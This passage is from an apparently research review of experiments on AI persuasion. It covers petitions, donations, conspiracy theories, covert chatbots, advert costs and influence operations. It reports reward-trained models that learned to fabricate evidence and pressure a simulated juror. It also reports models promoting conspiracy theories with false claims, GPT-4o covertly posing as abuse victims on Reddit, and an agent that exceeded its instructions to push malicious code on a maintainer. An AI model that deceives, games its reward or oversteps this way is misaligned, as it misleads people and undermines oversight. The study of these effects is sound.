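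In those ratings, calls to action, such as suggesting that the person contact a representative, were most strongly associated with changes of opinion. The change of opinion may have prompted the call to action, since a chatbot is more likely to propose a next step to someone who has already changed their mind.

### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Campaigns usually want people to sign, donate or vote, not just give a higher rating on a survey. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organization behind the petition.

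Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People also gave more to the organization, about 8 pence more on average in the first experiment. The effect on opinions in the second experiment was modest by comparison, at 0.15 standard deviations.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not gather the most signatures. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, neither figure rules out a moderate relationship. The same comparisons were still enough to show a strong correlation between how much people felt they had learned and how far their opinions moved (0.87 and 0.85).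 How much people felt they had learned had no such link with signing.

Of the eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and an instruction that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. The choice of strategy mattered much less for signing than for opinions, where some strategies had no significant effect.

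The likely reason is that the two outcomes depend on different people. Opinions moved mostly among those who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Someone whose support for nuclear disarmament rises from 20 to 35 out of 100 has changed their mind a good deal but still won't sign, whereas someone already at 85 can't move much further but may need only some encouragement to sign. A trial that measures only opinions would miss an AI's ability to mobilize people who already agree.

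This left it uncertain whether AI would still beat professionals at getting people to act. In the last experiment with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised about £824,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity after talking to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6, or to an AI about an unrelated topic. The researchers instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

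Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to Claude, and those who did gave larger amounts. Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven mechanisms that the researchers thought might drive giving, including emotion and having a clear plan. Uniformly higher ratings may just reflect a general sense of having been convinced, so they don't show which mechanism mattered. This experiment didn't include a throttled AI either, so it is unknown whether speed and length also explain Claude's success with donations.

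About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and made a new decision. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The first donation might be enough for a fundraiser, but the result gives no sign of a lasting habit of giving. The sums were also tiny, and giving away part of an unexpected pound is very different from setting up a monthly payment. Signing a petition is likewise a smaller commitment than changing one's vote.

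### Paid attention, typed text and strangers

The participants in all these trials had agreed to take part in a survey, and most were paid. In the expert trial, they typically spent 14 minutes discussing politics with a stranger. This affects human and AI persuaders alike, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the same conversation would be hard to arrange outside a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a message's reach tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness. Linch thinks AI's lead over professionals probably doesn't extend beyond the laboratory.

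The most important limit on the comparison with humans may be that the debaters had to type. They produced about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking, while people commonly speak at around 150. If the AI's advantage comes from producing more words, a debater or canvasser who could talk would close part of the gap, and could also use their voice and face to persuade. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video added little to the effect of political messages.

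An AI can also change opinions by voice. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) assigned 616 people in the UK either to talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or to record their own views. The researchers told some versions of the model to hold a position but not to persuade anyone. People still moved toward the model's assigned position, whichever side it held, and moved further when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. The experiment included no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI's advantage over them holds in speech.

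The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Much influence in ordinary life comes from friends, relatives and doctors, whom people have reasons to trust, and an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than they are. The human experts were debaters, and experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better.

The AI side of the comparison is out of date, because newer models have overtaken all those in the trials. The newer models may well be more persuasive, but they can't gain much from replying faster, since the tested models already answered in under a second. Any large improvement would have to come from better arguments, better tailoring to each person, or training aimed at persuasion.

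## What makes AI persuasive: training, facts, personal data and truth

Training AI to persuade and instructing it to give information have each increased its persuasiveness more than giving it personal data about the listener. The information doesn't have to be true to persuade people. In experiments with conspiracy theories, AI raised people's belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it, although instructing the AI to use only true claims removed most of its ability to mislead.

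### Size, training and instructions

The best evidence on what drives these effects comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. They varied each model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the participant.

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

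To isolate the effect of size, the researchers took open models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and gave them all the same conversational training. They measured size by the computation that went into a model's initial training, which for these models is about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in C went with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took about 50 times as much computation as the 8-billion-parameter version, so the trend predicts a gap of 1.59 × log₁₀(50), or about 2.7 points.

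Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasion. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), which are probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The two versions are probably the same size and differ only in their post-training, which OpenAI keeps private. If so, the post-training update added slightly more persuasion than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation (3.2 points).

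Hackenburg and colleagues also tested their reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on past conversations, which picked the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. Open models gained 2.3 points from this selection. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers warn that people with modest resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. However, the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o to choose its replies, so the experiment doesn't show that it could do as well on its own. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points. Both gains may understate the method's potential, because the drafts the reward model chose among all followed the same persuasion strategy, so it could not switch to a better one.

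Models instructed to use an information strategy, which concentrates on facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. The next-best strategy beat the plain request by 1.4 points. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the other person's values, did worse than the plain request, and so did deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences. However, Chen and colleagues later found that the information strategy made GPT-5 less persuasive.

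| Change | Gain in persuasion (pp) | Change in the share of accurate claims (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model picks each reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to give information | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |
| Ten times the training computation | +1.6 | Larger open models were more accurate |
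| Personal data about the listener | +0.4 | — |
| Training to imitate persuasive dialogues (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them produce more fact-checkable claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information strategy, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with so few strategies to compare, its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. In a broader analysis of all the conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion. The later experiment with a throttled AI also fits the explanation that models persuade more when they make more claims.

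### The loss of accuracy

A language model with web search rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the claims were less accurate where persuasion increased most. When the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and use of personal data. Such a system would move people 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across everything they tested. It would move people who initially disagreed 26.5 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate, while the average system made between five and six, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

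The evidence suggests that the inaccurate claims are a side effect of making so many claims rather than what persuades people. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful dialogues made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. Telling one model to use made-up information did not significantly change its persuasive effect, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

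A plausible explanation is that a model pushed to keep producing evidence runs out of facts it has learned well and starts guessing. If so, a better-informed model could be both more persuasive and more accurate.

### The dispute over personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues found that using personal data to tailor an AI's arguments made it slightly more persuasive, by 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). They tested three methods: putting the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it into the model's instructions, training models on conversations labeled with personal details such as age and party, and giving the same details to the reward model. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

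*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) seems to have found a much larger benefit in an experiment where 900 people debated GPT-4 or another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment's two best-known figures. GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without it, and had a "success rate" of 64.4%.

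The 81.2% and 64.4% figures are the same result in different units. An 81.2% increase in odds is an odds ratio of 1.812, and 1.812/(1 + 1.812) is 64.4%. When GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This doesn't mean that it changed the minds of 64.4% of its opponents.

More importantly, the 81.2% comes from comparing an AI that had personal data with a human who didn't, so it can't all be credited to the data. Dalmiere and colleagues nevertheless treat it as the effect of personalization and convert it to 0.33 standard deviations. If opinions in the *Science* experiments had a standard deviation of about 25 points, the effect of personal data there was less than 0.02 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without the data, so theirs is the better estimate of what the data adds.

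Personal data might still matter more in written messages than in conversations. Dalmiere and colleagues also describe four studies with 1,788 people, in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to the recipient were more persuasive than untailored ones. A written message can't adapt to the reader's objections, whereas in a conversation people tell the AI what they think and why, and any competent model can respond to that without a profile of them.

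### Heart rate and pupil size

Body signals could give a chatbot information that people don't put into words. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the person had chosen. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements for each turn and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

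Participants didn't know about this during the first two conversations. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 when it received their signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, opinions on another seven-point scale moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position when it had the signals. The 95% interval for that difference ran from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be close to zero. People moved at least one point toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

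The main weakness is that the chatbot received extra instructions along with the signals. A chatbot given the same instructions and random numbers instead of heart rates might have done just as well. In an earlier test, judges almost always noticed emotional adaptation when the chatbot had both the instructions and the data, but rarely when it had only one. This shows that the data changed what the chatbot wrote, but not that the chatbot identified anyone's emotions correctly. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, with a question mark in 68% of its replies instead of 92%, and this more assertive style could explain the result.

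After the researchers told participants about the sensors, the difference in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. But the disclosure always came halfway through, so people getting tired of the chatbot may also have contributed to the change. The experiment had 24 participants and a different topic in every conversation, so it is weak evidence, though it justifies running a larger one.

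### Training a model to persuade

Dalmiere and colleagues tested how several kinds of training affect a model's persuasiveness. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from which most of the tendency to refuse requests had already been removed. It still sometimes declined to make a text more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim so that it would favor the one that had changed more minds.

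The researchers randomly assigned 835 people to read texts on ten divisive issues from one of five sources: the model after each of its three stages of training, GPT-4, or a neutral source. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy training alone. Training on pairs added only 0.03, but with about 167 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 0.1 or 0.2.

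This seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, who found no detectable gain from imitation. But their models could already hold a conversation and argue, while Dalmiere's had just learned to write like a conspiracy website and so had more room to improve. More strangely, GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text, although GPT-4 models have been persuasive in many other trials. The format may have suited GPT-4 badly, so it is risky to generalize from this experiment to conversations.

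In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They trained small models as prosecutors in criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. A larger language model played a juror, and after each of three arguments it gave a probability that it would convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

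$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0$$

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability and μ₃ is the probability after the third argument. Nothing in the reward depended on whether an argument was honest.

Before training, the two main models raised a stubborn juror's probability estimate by 49 and 37 percentage points from a starting point of 10%. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, almost the maximum possible. Their fabricated claims also rose from about one per case to more than six. They misrepresented real evidence more often and pressured the juror directly to update its belief. Fabrication also increased in two settings outside the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

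No one had told the models to lie. The researchers compared 42 persuasion strategies and found that fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure were among those most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. Logical argument was also associated with success, but the models got no extra reward for persuading the juror that way.

Some of the fabrication was probably not deliberate. When Wei, Desai and colleagues gave the models made-up claims and asked whether they were true, the models accepted more of them as training went on. But a model trained to spot fabrications almost perfectly still produced them. Explaining which strategies were forbidden helped at first, but the models gradually returned to using them. In some cases, a model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning and then used one in its argument.

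Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden strategy that appeared in a case:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 - 0.3\sum_{k} x_k$$

Here x_k is 1 if the model used strategy k and 0 if it didn't. A lie that raises the juror's probability by 20 points now lowers the model's total reward. The penalty cut the use of forbidden strategies by more than half, but the models' persuasive effect grew by only about a quarter, compared with roughly doubling without the penalty. The best compromise was to train the models on a stronger model's honest arguments first and then apply the penalty.

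The penalty reduced pressure tactics more than distortion. One reason may be that each strategy counted only once, so a model that had already fabricated one claim could add five more without increasing the penalty. The measured improvement may also be overstated, because the same language model detected forbidden strategies during training and in the final test. The prosecutors could have learned to tell lies that this detector misses.

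### Simulated people as surrogates

These prosecutors never argued with a human, and the simulated juror may be a poor stand-in for one. The shift from 10% to 96% is far larger than the average effect in any of the human trials.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people and asked for their opinion after every message, rather than only at the beginning and end. About half the people barely changed their opinion, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then moved partly back. The researchers also reanalyzed 750 debates from Salvi's experiment and found that appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion.

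When Moore and colleagues simply asked language models to play a person, the models did not reproduce these patterns. The researchers therefore built a simulated person around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which a change in one alters the probability of the others. For example, someone's view on whether social media makes people stupid may depend partly on whether they think short videos reduce attention span. At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into separate claims. Each claim slightly strengthens or weakens the beliefs it bears on, and a language model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

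Another language model rated how human the conversations and changes of belief looked, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80, the Bayesian version 81 and an ordinary language model 65. The ordinary model was also too easy to persuade. Its beliefs moved toward those of a naive persuader, while the Bayesian version's moved slightly away. A system trained against the ordinary model could therefore be rewarded for arguments that would not persuade people.

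A better surrogate would help people test a system's persuasiveness without exposing anyone to it, but it would equally help people train a manipulative system. The Bayesian version covers only 27 debate topics, with three or four supporting beliefs each, and seeming human to a language model doesn't mean it can predict what a particular person will believe. Nobody in these studies used it to train a persuader and then tested the result on people.

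### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Fabrication worked on the simulated juror, but experiments on conspiracy theories give better evidence of whether false claims persuade people. These experiments began with attempts to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false.

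In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, about the paper. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They released corrected data in September 2026 as an update to *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected data include 2,094 believers instead of 2,190 and still show a reduction in belief of about 20%. *Science* was still evaluating the new analysis when it issued the warning. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. This is more reassuring than a reanalysis by the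 original team.

The method may also work on new conspiracy theories. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that chatbots countered theories before they became entrenched.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

These conversations might work because people trust an apparently neutral machine, enjoy a friendly exchange, or give in to the length of the replies. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed features like these one at a time. The 1,290 participants in the first experiment began with an average belief of 82 out of 100 in their chosen theory.

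| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied more on stories and on the harm such beliefs can do. The other differences could be due to chance. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so warning people about the AI's aim might reduce its influence by a few points without the experiment detecting it.

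Halving the length of the AI's replies cut the number of claims from about 26 per conversation to 18. If each claim added 0.3 points, as in the political experiments, losing eight or nine should have reduced the persuasive effect by about 2.6 points. Instead the estimated effect grew by 2.7 points, and the 95% interval excludes a drop of more than 1.5 points. The topics and models were different, so the two results don't directly conflict. But the number of claims may matter less when the AI knows exactly which evidence a person finds convincing and can answer it.

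A second experiment, with 903 people, compared a conversation with a single message tailored to the person's stated reasons. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. The message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with a 95% interval from 58% to 101%. This is consistent with the *Science* experiments, in which written messages had 66% to 71% of a conversation's effect.

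People who trusted AI more also changed their minds more, but trust isn't necessary, since even those with low trust moved by more than 10 points on average. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans could be about as effective if they had the same evidence to hand, though few people have it for every theory a believer might raise.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, so their belief could rise or fall. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking model rated about 91% of the theories false.

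| AI | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o limited to true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

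On average, arguing against conspiracy theories did not consistently change people's beliefs more than arguing for them. For both versions of GPT-4o that were free to lie, the shifts toward and away from the theories did not differ significantly. Claude moved people further toward the theories than away from them, while Gemini did the reverse. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since the released version of GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

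Large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. It seems easier for an AI to convince people that a theory might have some merit than to make them firm believers.

People may not have noticed that the AI was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them. But a pooled analysis of all four experiments suggests the opposite, so it is unclear which kind of conversation people generally prefer.

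### Limiting the AI to true claims

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI failed to argue for the theory. In these, it often began with accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. Even when the AI did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of its usual effect.

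The instruction only partly solved the problem, because true statements can also mislead. For example, an AI can mention that a government once ran a secret program without saying how it differed from the one the person suspects. Across the experiments, even conversations whose claims were among the most accurate raised belief in the theory they promoted. This kind of deception is harder to detect, because a fact-checker who examines each claim separately would find little wrong.

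Anyone who writes an AI's instructions can also leave out this instruction. A safeguard built into the model itself would be more reliable, and GPT-5.2 came close to having one. When instructed to promote the theory, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others. As a result, belief fell by 14.0 points in the conversations meant to raise it. The other three companies' models, available at the same time, complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, so the difference reflects how the companies trained their models more than what was technically possible.

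The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to post it. Arguments against the theory reduced the proportion of people who would post in its favor by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that proportion by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not statistically significant, and by less with Gemini. This may be because people worry about their reputation when they post something that could be false. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that private belief in a conspiracy theory can grow without a matching rise in public support for it.

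### Correcting the false beliefs

For ethical reasons, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues then told everyone who had talked to an AI promoting a conspiracy theory that it had misled them, and had an AI rebut its false claims in a second conversation. In the experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The researchers conclude that corrections more than undo the harm.

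Comparing people's belief after the correction with their starting point is a lenient test of the correction. People who heard only arguments against the theory ended up 12.1 points below their starting point, so those who were first misled and then corrected still believed the theory about 6 points more than they might have if the AI had argued against it from the beginning. Some of that gap may come from the correction itself, which focused on the false claims rather than on the whole theory.

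The correction also came immediately and with an explicit admission of deception. Someone misled by a chatbot in ordinary use may get no correction, or one that comes weeks later from a source they don't trust. The experiments did not test a delayed correction, or one that left the person to work out which of the two AIs was telling the truth.

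## Persuasion outside the laboratory

In an eight-week field experiment, a chatbot that covertly argued politics with its users barely changed their views. Outside persuasion trials, an AI has to get people's attention first, which seems to be the main reason its influence has been hard to find. Nobody has detected a large effect of AI on an election or a foreign propaganda campaign, although a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed.

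### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

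Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a binary measure of support for the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert effect may be zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and two groups that size typically differ by about 0.04 standard deviations, or somewhat less, by chance. The true effect could also be a few times larger than the estimate, but even 0.12 standard deviations would be only a third of the effect of the overt conversation.

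### Receiving and accepting

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first *receive* a message, and only then can they *accept* it. The average effect on a population is roughly

$$\text{average effect} = r \times a$$

where r is the share of people who receive the message and a is the average change among those who do. A survey experiment pushes r close to 1 by paying people to take part, so it measures a.

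Kalla's covert chatbot had no such guarantee. People who use a chatbot for recipes and work emails may go weeks without mentioning economic policy. If a covert argument were as effective as the overt conversation, the ratio of the two effects (0.034/0.36) would imply that only about 9% of users received one.

Other combinations fit equally well. Opinions drift back after a conversation, and arguments made in the second week had longer to fade than those in a conversation held at the end. If covertness halved the effect, and half of what remained had faded by the final measurement, then about 38% of users must have received a full argument. The amount of argument could also vary, since someone who mentions the policy in passing might get two sentences about it, whereas the overt conversation was entirely about the policy. Separating these explanations requires data on how often the topic came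 up and how much the chatbot argued each time.

There is some evidence that concealment itself weakens persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping chatbot tried to get people to choose sponsored products. With no restrictions, it succeeded about 61% of the time. When people knew in advance that it would promote some products, and those products were labeled "Sponsored", it succeeded 55.5% of the time, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, it succeeded only 40.7% of the time.

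*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. This is compatible with the earlier result, despite the apparent conflict, because secrecy can keep the listener from becoming suspicious but also stops the persuader from arguing openly. In the shopping experiment, not arguing openly reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness more than disclosure did. The same could be true of a covert political chatbot, but Kalla's covert and overt conditions also differed in timing and probably in the amount of argument, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from secrecy.

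Hiding that the persuader is a machine seems to matter even less. Chen and colleagues had some chatbots introduce themselves as human and others as AI, and found no difference in their effects immediately or five weeks later.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to persuade voters with a chatbot or an advert. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later, and the researchers used that figure as the lasting effect.

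For adverts, they considered YouTube videos that viewers can't skip. People pay less attention to these than to a video in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which leaves an effect of 0.05 points. Campaign professionals put the price at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each, and so

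$$\frac{\$0.05}{0.0005} = \$100 \text{ per persuaded voter}$$

For chatbots, they tried three ways of recruiting people and assumed that each conversation would keep its full 5-point effect. The last column below shows the results if every method, including the adverts, keeps 14% of its survey effect instead.

| Method | Cost of one view or conversation | Cost per persuaded voter (Chen and colleagues) | Cost if 14% of the effect survives |
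|---|---|---|---|
| Unskippable YouTube advert | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The chatbot's apparent advantage therefore depends on treating the two methods differently. The experts estimated that 14% of the effect of YouTube adverts would survive, and nobody knows the right figure for chatbots. It is probably below 100%, since people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific did. The researchers also counted anyone who typed a single message as having had a full conversation. Based on Google's figures, adverts would cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. At that price, their cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $5 and $16, even if only 1% of the effect survived.

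The same numbers show how reach can cancel out persuasiveness. The Meta adverts with a reward reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. That is 0.88%. Even if each of those conversations had the full 5-point effect, the average effect per person reached would be

$$0.0088 \times 5 \approx 0.044 \text{ points}$$

The YouTube advert is assumed to be a hundred times less persuasive per person who receives it, and it has an effect of 0.05 points on everyone who sees it. The two are almost equal. If the advert keeps 14% of its effect, it is about 16 times as effective per person reached.

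A more persuasive model would help only a little. In the newer trial by Chen and colleagues, chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of an advert on the same tuition question. An improvement of that size would lower the chatbot costs from $48–$74 to about $32–$49 under the original assumptions, but more than 99% of the people who saw the Meta advert would still not have a proper conversation.

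Reaching enough people is a separate problem. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, which would yield about 21,000 votes at the 1% rate. Prolific has around 110,000 active US users, so talking to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advert to 130 million adults might yield 57,000, but a university ran these adverts, and people tend to respond better to universities than to other organizations.

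### The Reddit experiment

One covert experiment seems to have found much stronger effects on people who hadn't signed up for a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich had GPT-4o post through anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Linch writes that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. The AI also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor who specialized in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

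The forum's users had not agreed to the experiment. It drew a backlash after it became public in 2025, and the researchers scrapped the study instead of publishing it, so other scientists have no finished paper to check.

Even if the 98th percentile is accurate, it is hard to interpret. If most people who comment on a forum like this rarely change anyone's mind, an account could outrank nearly all of them with a modest success rate. The ranking also relies on users saying that a comment changed their view, whereas the trials measured views before and after. And a moving personal story may have persuaded people who would have dismissed the same argument without one, so the ranking doesn't isolate GPT-4o's skill at arguing.

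Linch compares the result with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile, and takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do. This inference is weak because the contractors judged how good the arguments were, while the forum result concerned whether people changed their minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues cite research showing that how persuasive a message seems rarely predicts how persuasive it is.

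Linch's stronger point is that someone who uses AI for illegitimate persuasion will probably lie about who is speaking, which ethical experiments can't fully reproduce. The forum still provides little evidence about reach, because its users had asked strangers to argue with them and so, like survey participants, were almost certain to receive the message.

### Influence operations and false identities

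Governments and propagandists use AI to try to influence people. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists state-linked groups that invent identities to get hired as IT workers at Western companies, extremist groups that use AI to recruit on a larger scale, and influence operations that use it to write quickly in many languages. In a July 2026 test at the institute, an AI agent working on a cybersecurity challenge exceeded its instructions and pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI cautions that such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

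The estimated reach of these operations has usually been tiny. Tadepalli reviews OpenAI's reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report rated five of them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, meaning none drew much engagement from real audiences. Many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

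These operations mostly used AI to produce more text for less money. That does little to attract readers, and may make them harder to attract if everyone else can also produce more text. The reports cover only what OpenAI found on its own service, so they wouldn't include operations that avoided detection or ran an open model on their own computers.

### Two accounts of the missing effects

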